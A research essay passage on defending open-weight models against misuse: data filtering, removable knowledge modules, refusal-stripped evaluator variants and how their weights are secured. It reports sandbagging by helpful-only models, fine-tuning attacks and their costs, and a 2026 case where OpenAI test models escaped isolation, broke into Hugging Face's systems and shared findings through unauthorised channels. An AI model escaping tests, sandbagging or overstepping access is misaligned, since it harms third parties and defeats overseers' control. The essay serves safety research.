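The proof covers only defences that depend on slowing training. SEAM, for example, also relies on harmful training damaging the model's general ability, and the proof does not show whether that can work. It also does not rule out keeping hazardous material out of the training data as a defence. The argument about distance assumes that the released weights are already close to what the attacker wants, which is less plausible for a model that never learned the subject. Reaching θ\* faster also does not help an attacker who lacks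 the text to train on.

Rosati and colleagues suggest that real security might come from encryption or from hardware that checks what it is running. Either might work, but Casper and colleagues point out that a model locked this way is no longer open-weight in the usual sense, because users cannot run all of it independently.

### How much a failure counts against the next defence

A successful attack shows that a particular model's safeguard can be broken, but not that the underlying method can't be fixed. Hossain and colleagues improved Booster's performance by tuning it, and Tamirisa and colleagues strengthened TAR by training against an attack that had beaten it. Such repairs address attacks that are already known.

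Whether a new defence is likely to fail as an earlier one did depends on why the earlier one failed. If the cause was a contaminated dataset, the new defence may well avoid the mistake. If the cause was that the knowledge was still in the weights, or that the developer had prepared for a shorter attack, any new defence with the same weakness is likely to fail too. Qi and colleagues compare the field with research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. After a decade of that research, defences from leading conferences were still being broken with small changes to the attack. That record justifies doubting a new defence of a familiar type until an independent team has tested it, but it is weak evidence against a defence that works on a different principle.

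Until then, which assumption is cautious depends on the decision. A developer deciding whether to release a model should assume that outsiders will break the safeguard, and so set F, the fraction of misusers who can convert the model, close to 1. An evaluator deciding how carefully to guard a stripped copy would be reckless to assume the same, because it makes the copy look almost harmless. If the safeguard turned out to work, a leak would give most misusers something they could not have made themselves.

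## Keeping hazardous knowledge out of the training data

Stripping the refusals from a model helps an attacker little if the model never learned the subject. The model will no longer refuse, but its answers will be poor. To get good answers, the attacker has to train the model on the subject or supply the missing information with the question.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how well filtering the training data protects a model. The team trained several language models from scratch, some on unfiltered data and others on data with text related to biological threats removed. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open language models. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, so any difference between them should come from what the filter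 removed.

### A filter in two stages

In the first stage, a language model listed terms from documents on the unwanted subject, and a program searched for them in every training document. Documents with fewer than two of the terms stayed in the training data without further checks. This cleared about 92% of the collection with very little computation.

In the second stage, a small classifier reads each remaining document and discards it if it looks too close to the unwanted subject. The team trained this classifier on 198,184 labelled documents, including some on harmless biology, so that it would keep texts that merely mention a pathogen. The classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computing used to train the model. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips.

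In practice, the filtering relied mostly on the word search. O'Brien and colleagues preferred discarding harmless text to missing hazardous text, so during the main part of training both versions of the filter discarded every document the search flagged, or 8.42% of the total. They used the classifier only in a short final phase, and only for the weaker version of the filter, where it cut the share of discarded documents from 9.36% to 4.96%.

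They measured the result with questions from WMDP. A model could score 46% on its biology section just by choosing the longest answer, so they removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They built a second test of 1,076 questions that hides the options and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer. The filtered models scored about as well as chance on this second test. On the multiple-choice questions they did much worse than the unfiltered model, though circuit breaking lowered scores further.

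O'Brien and colleagues found no drop in performance on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. They caution that removing so much text might have effects that standard tests miss.

### Ten thousand steps of retraining

The team then fine-tuned the models on text about the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models learned some of it, but their scores stayed well below the unfiltered model's, according to the lead author's summary in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps.

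Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not raise the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, much as it had undone TAR in Qi and colleagues' tests. This is good evidence that the knowledge was absent from the filtered models, not just suppressed.

An attack that altered the filtered models' internal activations did surprisingly well at raising their multiple-choice scores, but it failed on the test without answer options. The team suspects that it taught the models tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

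The team tried to strengthen the filter by teaching the models false information, but this failed. They had another model rewrite documents on the subject with errors, and added these to the last phase of training. The filtered models often scored higher afterwards, perhaps because even wrong biology made them more familiar with the kind of question in the test.

The University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly available AI models performing dangerous* (2025) quotes co-author Stephen Casper as saying the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The paper is more cautious, describing 10,000 training steps as not very much in absolute terms.

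### Information supplied with the question

Filtering does not stop a model from using hazardous information that the user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer with a particular passage at hand but would struggle to answer without it. The filtered models did well when the passage came with the question. Circuit breaking worked better because it interferes with how a model processes hazardous text, wherever the text comes from. A model with both defences usually failed to use the passage.

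However, no defence in the study survived an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied passages. Fine-tuning can remove the circuit breaking, and the passages then provide the missing knowledge.

How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the passage. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model would offer limited help, because a person who can find the right text could read it themselves. That seems fair for a single fact, but it is less reassuring for a model that could combine dozens of papers and work out how they apply to the user's problem. A 6.9-billion-parameter model could not do that well.

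A commenter on O'Brien's summary raised the related objection that a capable model might reconstruct the missing knowledge from the science it is allowed to learn. This would take the same reasoning that makes the model useful elsewhere, so a developer could not remove that ability without making the model less useful. The experiments with small models do not settle whether this would happen, because these models reason poorly with or without a filter. In a later note, O'Brien also expects aggressive filtering to stop working as models improve, and worries that companies treat it as a robust solution.

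### What it would cost to undo Deep Ignorance

The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* was cheap. O'Brien and colleagues report that their four fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two chips. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) infer that one run takes about 10 chip-hours, or $50 at $5 per chip-hour. They conclude that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100.

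A rough check supports the $50. Training takes about six computing operations per parameter per token, so a run on 305 million tokens takes

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3.05 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

One chip running at about a third of its top speed would finish in roughly ten hours. The forum essay on biological risk estimated that undoing one case of filtering in a model of about this size would cost about $200. The difference between the two estimates is too small to matter to an attacker.

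Neither figure should be treated as the cost of a full reversal, though. According to O'Brien, the $50 run left the filtered model well below an otherwise identical unfiltered model, so complete recovery would take more computing.

The estimate also assumes that the attacker has suitable training data, which Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge may not be true. O'Brien and colleagues think data could become the main obstacle. WMDP's datasets and tests, which cover only harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, cost more than $200,000 to create. O'Brien and colleagues suggest good data for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need considerable help from experts. In that case, the data would cost hundreds of times as much as the computing.

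F, the fraction of misusers who can convert the model, would then depend mainly on who can assemble the data. Almost any organised group could pay $100 for the computing, so F would be close to 1 if the data were freely available. If assembling the data takes a specialist, F could be low, but only until somebody shared the data or a restored variant.

### Protein models from 8 million to 3 billion parameters

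In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues reported a study of filtering in protein language models. These models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as ordinary language models learn from words. Biologists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually release them openly, which raises the concern that someone could use them to help design a dangerous virus.

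The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and elsewhere, trained models of five sizes using the architecture of ESM-2, a widely used protein model. They compared a full training set with filtered versions. The narrowest filter removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.11% of the sequences. The broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, about 4.8%.

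Filtering made the models worse at predicting missing parts of viral proteins, with almost no effect on other proteins. The damage grew with model size. On tests of mutation effects, filtering significantly lowered scores for viral proteins only in the two largest models. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

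Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in text models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that a small model improves on any subject mainly by learning how language works in general, which a filter does not prevent. A larger model gains more from the details of the subject, which the filter removes. So far, larger models have not worked out the missing knowledge by themselves, although all of these models are far smaller than the leading ones.

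The loss on viral proteins was also uneven, which the average does not show. In the largest model under one filter, one virus family accounted for about 77.5% of the loss in predicting missing parts. Wider filtering also had diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, removing 42 times as many sequences increased the loss by a factor of only about 1.6.

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models and recorded when each matched an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how much computation this took, and what it cost, for one group of viral proteins. An exaFLOP here is 10¹⁸ computing operations. The dollar figures use the study's assumptions about chip speed and price, which work out to about $3.30 per exaFLOP.

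| Parameters | Computing needed to catch up | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 exaFLOPs | under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs | about $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs | about $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 exaFLOPs | $47 to $79 |

The retrained models lost a little accuracy on other proteins, but much less than they regained on viral ones. Maiwald and colleagues concluded that filtering is moderately effective but not durable against someone with a modest budget and the right data.

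Larger models clearly needed more fine-tuning steps to catch up. They learned more from each step, but filtering had also left them further behind. Rathi and Radford had found that larger text models needed proportionally less retraining, but Maiwald and colleagues found the reverse when they trained models of every size on the same amount of data.

These figures give another estimate of k, the exponent in the forum essay's formula for how cost grows with the number of parameters. Between 150 million and 3 billion parameters, k is about 1.2 to 1.5. Between 650 million and 3 billion alone, it could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.2, because the researchers tested the largest model at only a few points. At 700 billion parameters, a k of 0.7 would put the cost between $2,000 and $4,000, while a k of 1.5 would put it above $160,000. Both estimates extrapolate to a model more than 200 times larger than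 the largest one tested, and the cost would fall over time as computing gets cheaper.

The study has several other weaknesses. The researchers trained each model only once and for less time than the original ESM-2, and they expect longer training to make the filter's effect larger. They also tried only one kind of attack, and another may need less computing. As in *Deep Ignorance*, they counted the computing an attack needs but not the work of finding and preparing data. Maiwald and colleagues consider this reasonable for protein models, where data is less of an obstacle than it may be elsewhere. The tests measure how well a model predicts properties of viral proteins, and nobody yet knows how to translate that into a risk of harm.

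### Filters on models in public use

Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, is the best-known biological model with such a filter. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. ESM3-open's developers left out a large set of viral proteins, which made the model considerably worse at predicting mutation effects in those proteins and hardly worse elsewhere.

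Researchers have since shown that fine-tuning can restore some of what Evo 2's developers left out. No unfiltered Evo 2 exists for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the lost ability came back. Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that fine-tuning can sometimes recover excluded knowledge quickly, and that a filtered model may contain some signals useful for dangerous work even before tampering.

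Undoing the filter doesn't necessarily take much skill either. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes how a person without expertise in biology reversed Evo 2's exclusions in a single weekend with the help of Claude Code, a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs software), which never refused. GovAI judges the actual risk to be low because other public models already outperform Evo 2. But the case gives less reason to expect that a lack of expertise will hold attackers back. Maiwald and colleagues had noted that some people may not be able to fine-tune a model, and a coding agent can now do much of that work for them.

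Filtering does not always have much effect. In gpt-oss, for example, it appears to have done little. Anthropic had more success. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This reduced the model's margin over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% and preserved the useful abilities they tested, but about two-thirds of the margin remained.

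Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filter explain much of this variation. Outsiders can't easily check, because developers often don't report how much data they removed or how much computing the filtering took. On the evidence so far, filtering also seems to work better on a whole field of science or engineering than on a narrow topic within it. Filtering may be harder still where harmful and useful knowledge are almost the same, as in attacking and defending computer networks.

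Filtering is also a poor way to prevent bad behaviour that requires no special knowledge. Other researchers removed toxic and other harmful text from training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to be abusive from very little text, whereas precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents and are lost when those documents are removed. A filtered model therefore still needs refusal training.

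### Confining the knowledge to a removable part

Filtering the data gives a developer one model that lacks the knowledge. To offer a more knowledgeable version to vaccine researchers, for example, the developer would have to train a second model. Filters also make mistakes, and a developer has to choose between missing hazardous text and losing useful text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites the example of the classifier from *Deep Ignorance*, which catches 98% of the documents it should, but more than half of the documents it flags are harmless.

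Their alternative, Selective Gradient Masking or SGTM, leaves the hazardous text in the training data and controls where the model stores what it learns. The developer reserves a small part of each layer for the hazardous subject and sorts the data into three groups:

- Text that clearly belongs to the subject changes only the reserved weights.
- For text that clearly does not, the developer switches the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.
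- Everything else changes all the weights in the usual way.

At the end of training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. This should remove the hazardous knowledge, which remains in the copy of the model from before this step.

Shilov and colleagues tried this on a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. They then measured how much fine-tuning each protected model needed to predict biology text as well as an ordinary model.

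| Method | Steps to recover | Tokens on the removed subject |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related fields | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM resisted tampering for as long as the strictest filter did, while preserving more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment. But training took about 5% or 6% more compute to reach the same general performance.

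Its main advantage is that it tolerates mislabelled data. In a second experiment, the team trained a model on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The final model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changes those same weights, so removing them also removes most of what the model learned from that text. The share that leaked into the rest of the model was smaller in larger models, though the largest in this experiment had only 64 million parameters.

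Roland and colleagues extend the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject to every layer of the model. A layer's output is

h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

Here h_in is the layer's input and E₁ is the main component, which is always on, so m₁ is 1. Each other component is a module for one subject, and its m is 1 if the developer switches it on and 0 if not. Four such modules give 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations, all from one training run.

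The team tested GRAM on virology, computer security, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. An 800-million-parameter model with all but one module removed behaved much like a model trained on filtered data. The filtered models took five times as much computing to train because each combination needed its own training run. When the researchers labelled only half of the data, GRAM removed knowledge much better than filtering did. A GRAM model with a module removed predicted text on that subject only as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while a filtered model did as well as one 85% of the way through.

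Even 60% leaves the model far from ignorant of the subject. A model of this size gets much of its skill at predicting virology papers from general English and general science, which no module can isolate. Roland and colleagues tested GRAM against an attack that used about half a million tokens per subject, much weaker than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. They expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the knowledge, and they don't know how refusal training and other later stages of training would affect the separation.

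Both teams intend the fuller version for trusted users, such as people in medical research or biosecurity. Roland and colleagues add that a developer could delete the sensitive modules before releasing a model's weights. Outsiders would then have to teach the model the missing subject, much as with a filtered model. But anyone who stole a deleted module could probably add it back to the public weights, and the modules are small enough to copy easily, at about 49 million parameters each in the 800-million-parameter model. The developer would therefore have to guard each module as carefully as a complete model.

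Many leading models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialised components, called experts. Shilov and colleagues did not test their method on such models. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes moving hazardous knowledge into experts that a developer can remove.

### Why the unfiltered twin is public

O'Brien and colleagues published the unfiltered version of their model along with the filtered ones. On the *Deep Ignorance Unfiltered* page on Hugging Face, they offer it to researchers who want to study how training data shapes a model. This seems odd for a project about keeping knowledge out of public models, because anyone who wants the missing knowledge can download the unfiltered model instead of fine-tuning a filtered one.

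The team judged the release acceptable because the models are less capable than other open-weight models already available. They had stopped improving the unfiltered model once it scored 50% on the WMDP biology questions. The project also dealt only with harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, used existing datasets and introduced no new attacks. As a precaution, the team withheld the documents that the filter had removed, which fits their view that data is the hardest thing for an attacker to obtain.

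The twin adds almost no marginal hazard because better substitutes were already public. Its release is little help in deciding how to treat an unfiltered twin of a leading model, which might have no substitute.

Maiwald and colleagues made the opposite choice and released neither their models nor their fine-tuning code. Their unfiltered models predict mutation effects about as well as the public ESM-2 models, so a leak of those models might not have added much risk either. But the team had shown that an attacker could restore a filtered model for less than $80, and they considered that finding a possible hazard.

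## The variants evaluators make and how they are kept

A model's score on a test of dangerous ability depends on how often it answers and how often its answers are right. Suppose a model refuses 80% of the questions and gets half of the others right. It scores 10%, the same as a model that answers everything but knows very little. Stripping the refusals might raise the first model's score to 50% but would not change the second's. An evaluator who saw only the two original scores could not tell which release was more dangerous.

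Leaving the refused questions out of the total doesn't solve the problem, because a model is most likely to refuse the most alarming questions, so the rest are a poor sample of the test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists refusals among the faults that can push a score below a model's real ability, and recommends reporting how many test items refusals affected.

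Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured knowledge and willingness separately and multiplied them:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of WMDP questions a model gets right, and compliance is the share of openly harmful requests it answers. The safety gap is the stripped model's value minus the released model's value.

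They tested Llama-3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on the biology questions rose with size, from about 55% to about 85%, and stripping refusals barely changed it. Most of the released models complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests, while the stripped ones complied with up to 95%. At 95% compliance, effective dangerous capability would be about 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.81 for the largest. For the released models it stayed below 0.05 at almost every size, so someone who tested only those would have concluded that larger models were no more dangerous than small ones. The gap in effective dangerous capability between stripped and released models also widened with size in the Qwen-2.5 family.

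The measure is crude because it assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on harmless exam questions. Dombrowski and colleagues concede that this may overstate the danger. The models also had only ordinary safeguards, so the results don't show how large the gap would be for a model built to resist tampering.

An evaluator with the weights may not need a stripped variant for multiple-choice tests. Dombrowski and colleagues recorded which option the model rated most probable, even when its written reply would have been a refusal. This does not work for long written answers or for tasks that require using software over many steps, which are closer to what a misuser would want from the model.

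### Who asks for unrestricted versions

In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, asked developers to give outside evaluators a helpful-only version of each model alongside the version meant for release. It also asked that evaluators be able to switch safeguards on and off and fine-tune the model through an API. The institute argued that evaluators need this access because they must draw out a model's capabilities as fully as possible to judge the risk and decide whether the safeguards are sufficient.

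Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, make a similar commitment to give independent evaluators adequate access to their most capable models. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), examples of such access include "model version(s) with the fewest safety mitigations implemented". That wording is weaker than the UK institute's request, because a company that has never made a helpful-only version could offer whatever version has the fewest safeguards, even if it still refuses some requests. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the Code calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what this means in practice.

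Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a helpful-only version in a test of whether models can run influence campaigns with little human help. Anthropic supplies a different version, Mythos itself, to trusted partners with safeguards lifted in high-risk fields. Mythos 5.1 still refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models, so even a trusted customer's copy can be more restricted than the one evaluators test.

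### OpenAI's worst-case versions of gpt-oss

OpenAI's 2025 study of gpt-oss is a detailed public example of an evaluator making such variants. Wallace and colleagues started from a nearly finished copy of the larger gpt-oss model. They made the stripped and biology-trained versions described earlier, and the biology training included practice in researching answers with a web browser. They made a third version by training the model on capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

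The team wanted to know whether the altered models came near the level OpenAI calls "High". In biology, a model reaches this level if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged o3 below High in both biology and computer security, so the team compared the altered models with it. The team also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see whether its release would add to what the public already had.

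| Biology test | Biology-trained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
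| Troubleshooting protocols that are not online | Worse | Better than its competitors |

The model exceeded the expert baseline on the long written answers, but that baseline was only about 20%, which makes the result less impressive. It did not reach the 54% expert baseline for finding errors in protocols, even though part of its extra training targeted that skill. On four further tests run with SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a web browser.

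The computer security results were weaker. The original gpt-oss never refused these tests, so removing its refusals could not raise its scores. The extra training raised its score on professional-level puzzles by less than the margin of error, and no version beat o3. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Most failures came from poor time management, clumsy use of tools and abandoning promising approaches too early, and training in computer security did little to fix these problems.

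An attacker can also try again. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. They thought this many attempts might be feasible for a well-resourced attacker searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

OpenAI's researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but did not significantly advance what was already possible. This conclusion contributed to the company's decision to release the model in August 2025.

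The comparison with other open-weight models probably overestimated how much gpt-oss would add, because the team did not give those models the same extra training and so probably underestimated their worst case. But the team may also have underestimated gpt-oss itself, since it used little training data and basic software tools, and did not put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out before pre-training. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that adding those documents might have produced further gains.

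The findings on computer security are now out of date. In 2025, every model the team had evaluated was well below High in that field. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out a higher level, "Critical", for its forthcoming model Astra.

The biology version contained much more than a refusal-stripped copy would. OpenAI had also trained it in web research and on material that took expertise to assemble, using its most effective training methods. If this version had leaked, even people who could already strip gpt-oss would have gained something, though probably not very much, because Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the missing refusals and the browser. Anyone could give a stripped copy a browser, but the copy would lack the training in using it.

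### When the variant itself misleads

Attempts to remove a model's refusals can change its other behaviour and may not remove all of them. In 2026, researchers from the MATS and Anthropic Fellows programmes, which support work on AI safety, tested five models of this kind. Three were Anthropic's helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The other two were versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models with refusals removed.

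The helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 still refused many harmful requests, and the helpful-only Opus 4.5 refused some. An evaluator who assumes that a helpful-only model never refuses could therefore mistake a refusal for a lack of ability, the error the variant is supposed to prevent.

A model may also stop refusing without becoming more informative. The team asked Qwen models about topics that the Chinese government considers sensitive. An ordinary Qwen3.5 model refused or gave the government's view 93.5% of the time. A version with the refusals stripped never refused, but it gave the government's view 96.5% of the time. If the same thing happened in a test of dangerous knowledge, evaluators would measure a refusal rate of zero even though the model still withheld what it knew.

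Evaluators must also check for sandbagging, which means deliberately scoring below one's ability. The researchers gave models simple arithmetic problems, along with a goal and information suggesting that a high score would interfere with it. The helpful-only Opus 4.5 sandbagged much more often than the ordinary version. In its written reasoning, the ordinary version often identified the situation as a test and rejected the premise, while the helpful-only version put the assigned goal ahead of accuracy. The setup was artificial, and the other four helpful-only models sandbagged as much as their ordinary counterparts or less. Still, the result shows that removing refusals can make a capability score less reliable.

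Some of the faults concern behavior more than knowledge. Three of the five models sometimes gave harmful or extreme answers to questions that did not call for them, and most of the five supported users' delusions. Most also kept helping with harmful requests when their instructions told them to refuse. This may matter little in a biology exam, but it matters more when a model can act on a computer and the evaluator relies on instructions to limit what it does.

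The researchers then trained their own helpful-only models to find out where the faults came from. Simple training to comply with harmful requests reproduced many of the faults. Similar amounts of training on harmless material did not produce the same extreme behaviour. A more elaborate method, which also taught the models a consistent helpful-only character, fixed most of the problems, but the models still often supported delusions, and one version of the method made sandbagging more common. A carefully made variant can therefore give a better estimate of the worst case than a quickly stripped one, but evaluators still need to check it for refusals and sandbagging.

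Even a faultless variant can score too low if the evaluator gives it too few resources. OpenAI's playbook cites computer security tests by the UK institute in which raising the limit on how much text a model could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the higher limit, so the tests did not measure the model's maximum ability.

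### Who holds the weights

Outside researchers can make their own variants of an open-weight model, as Dombrowski and colleagues did on their own hardware. They then hold a complete stripped copy that the developer cannot monitor or withdraw. With a closed model, outside evaluators can use a helpful-only version through an API while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

Charnock and colleagues divide evaluators' access to a model into three kinds. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send requests and read the answers, and sometimes the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some information from inside the model, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access covers all the internal workings and lets the evaluator fine-tune the model. They combine the kind of access with the amount of background information an evaluator receives to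 form three access levels, AL1 to AL3. They suggest the lowest level for minor updates and the highest for models that make a large jump in ability.

How much an evaluator can see inside a model is separate from how readily the model complies with requests. An evaluator with only black-box access may still be using a helpful-only version with the external filters switched off. Someone who stole that evaluator's password could misuse the model only until the developer noticed and closed the account, whereas someone who copied the weights could keep using them indefinitely.

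Some white-box methods also work through an API, so an evaluator can study a model closely without receiving its weights. Charnock and colleagues recommend this arrangement, along with temporary accounts that expire automatically, records of what each user does, and access limited to what the work requires. They also consider whether a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to help with a cyberattack. But they warn that evaluators with too little access may miss dangerous abilities.

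Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, approach the same problem from the security side. Their report for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, with support from Google. It sorts the dangers of outside access into seven categories:

- theft of the model
- theft of enough know-how to rebuild it
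- tampering with the model
- getting around its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen login details
- access that continues after a test has ended

The report then uses a matrix to rate the severity of each of these risks under six types of access, from sending queries to using the developer's computing infrastructure. Developers and evaluators can use the ratings to choose protections. For a helpful-only model behind an API, stolen logins and access that outlasts the test are the obvious concerns. Theft and accidental exposure matter more when the evaluator has the weights.

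The ratings come from expert judgement, and Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. They consider only closed models, so their framework does not cover researchers who download an open-weight model and remove its refusals themselves, even though these researchers hold the complete weights.

One of their examples shows that a model's weights can leak when many people receive them. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. LLaMA was an ordinary model, not a variant altered by an evaluator, but anyone who sends a stripped variant to a group of trusted researchers takes the same risk.

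The UK institute acknowledges that evaluators' work might produce systems more dangerous than the ones they received, and that the more dangerous systems would need stronger protection. It limits access to named groups of staff who need it, and uses code names for companies and testing exercises. It also hires specialists to look for weaknesses in its own systems.

### When models escaped their tests

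In July 2026 a group of OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that they included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, all with "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes". The company had also left out the filters that normally block dangerous activity, to measure the models' maximum cyber ability. The phrase "reduced cyber refusals" could describe either a retrained copy or the usual weights run with different settings.

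The models acted from inside OpenAI's own test, and the company's account does not describe anyone outside obtaining their weights, so this was not a leak. Afterwards, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and cut off researchers' access to it.

The reduced refusals were probably only part of the cause. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models broke in to look for answers to the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and the models kept trying increasingly risky methods instead of giving up. They also shared discoveries through unauthorised channels. Earlier training had rewarded some forms of cheating, which may have made this behaviour more likely. In later tests, running a model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure by a factor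 of more than 100.

OpenAI already had a system that monitored models' written reasoning for signs of dangerous behaviour, but did not use it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. A monitor that only alerts staff does not stop a model from attempting a task, so evaluators can use one and still measure the model's maximum ability. However, somebody must respond to the alerts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a different monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but that the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue.

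OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that two outside evaluators had similar problems that summer. The UK institute had deliberately given models internet access and disabled their computer security filters for a test that began on 25 July. It later found 19 occasions on which models had gone beyond the limits of the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models. In one of those two, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another company's model had left exposed online. The institute contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it.

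The other incident took place at Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error left them connected. The name of an invented target happened to match a real web address, and a model attacked the real site using a method that OpenAI described as basic.

The earlier worked example counts only leaks, so it leaves out the damage a variant can do by escaping a test. Such damage does not require a misuser to have a copy, so this part of the variant's marginal hazard remains even if everyone can strip refusals from the original model. However, an ordinary model might have done some of the same damage.

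OpenAI tightened its procedures over the following weeks. On 4 August it announced a review of how it works with outside evaluators, including how it handles requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, how tests are isolated and monitored, how passwords are handled, and when tests must stop. On 7 August it announced stronger protection and encryption for the weights of its more capable models, and promised to give outside evaluators recommended security controls for high-risk tests. By 26 August it also required monitoring of models' reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use software tools in training or evaluations.

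## Does a working safeguard concentrate hazard in the evaluator's variant?

A better safeguard makes the public model safer, but it may also make the evaluator's stripped copy more dangerous to lose, because fewer people could make one themselves. The argument has four premises:

1. The safeguard raises the conversion cost for outsiders.
2. The evaluator still gets a fully capable version, either by paying that cost or by starting from a copy without the safeguard.
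3. That version could escape.
4. No equally capable substitute is freely available.

If all four hold, the variant's marginal hazard and hazard share both rise as the safeguard improves, as they do down the rows of the first worked example.

A limited search found no published source that states the whole argument. The closest is *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), which warns that deliberately training dangerous models is risky even when done only for safety work. It distinguishes fine-tuning an existing model with off-the-shelf methods from work that could count as a research contribution in its own right. It compares the latter to "gain-of-function" research in virology, where scientists give a virus new abilities in order to study them, and suggests that it may need very high security and a demanding risk assessment. This supports the second and third premises, but the paper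 does not discuss how the safeguards on a public model change the danger.

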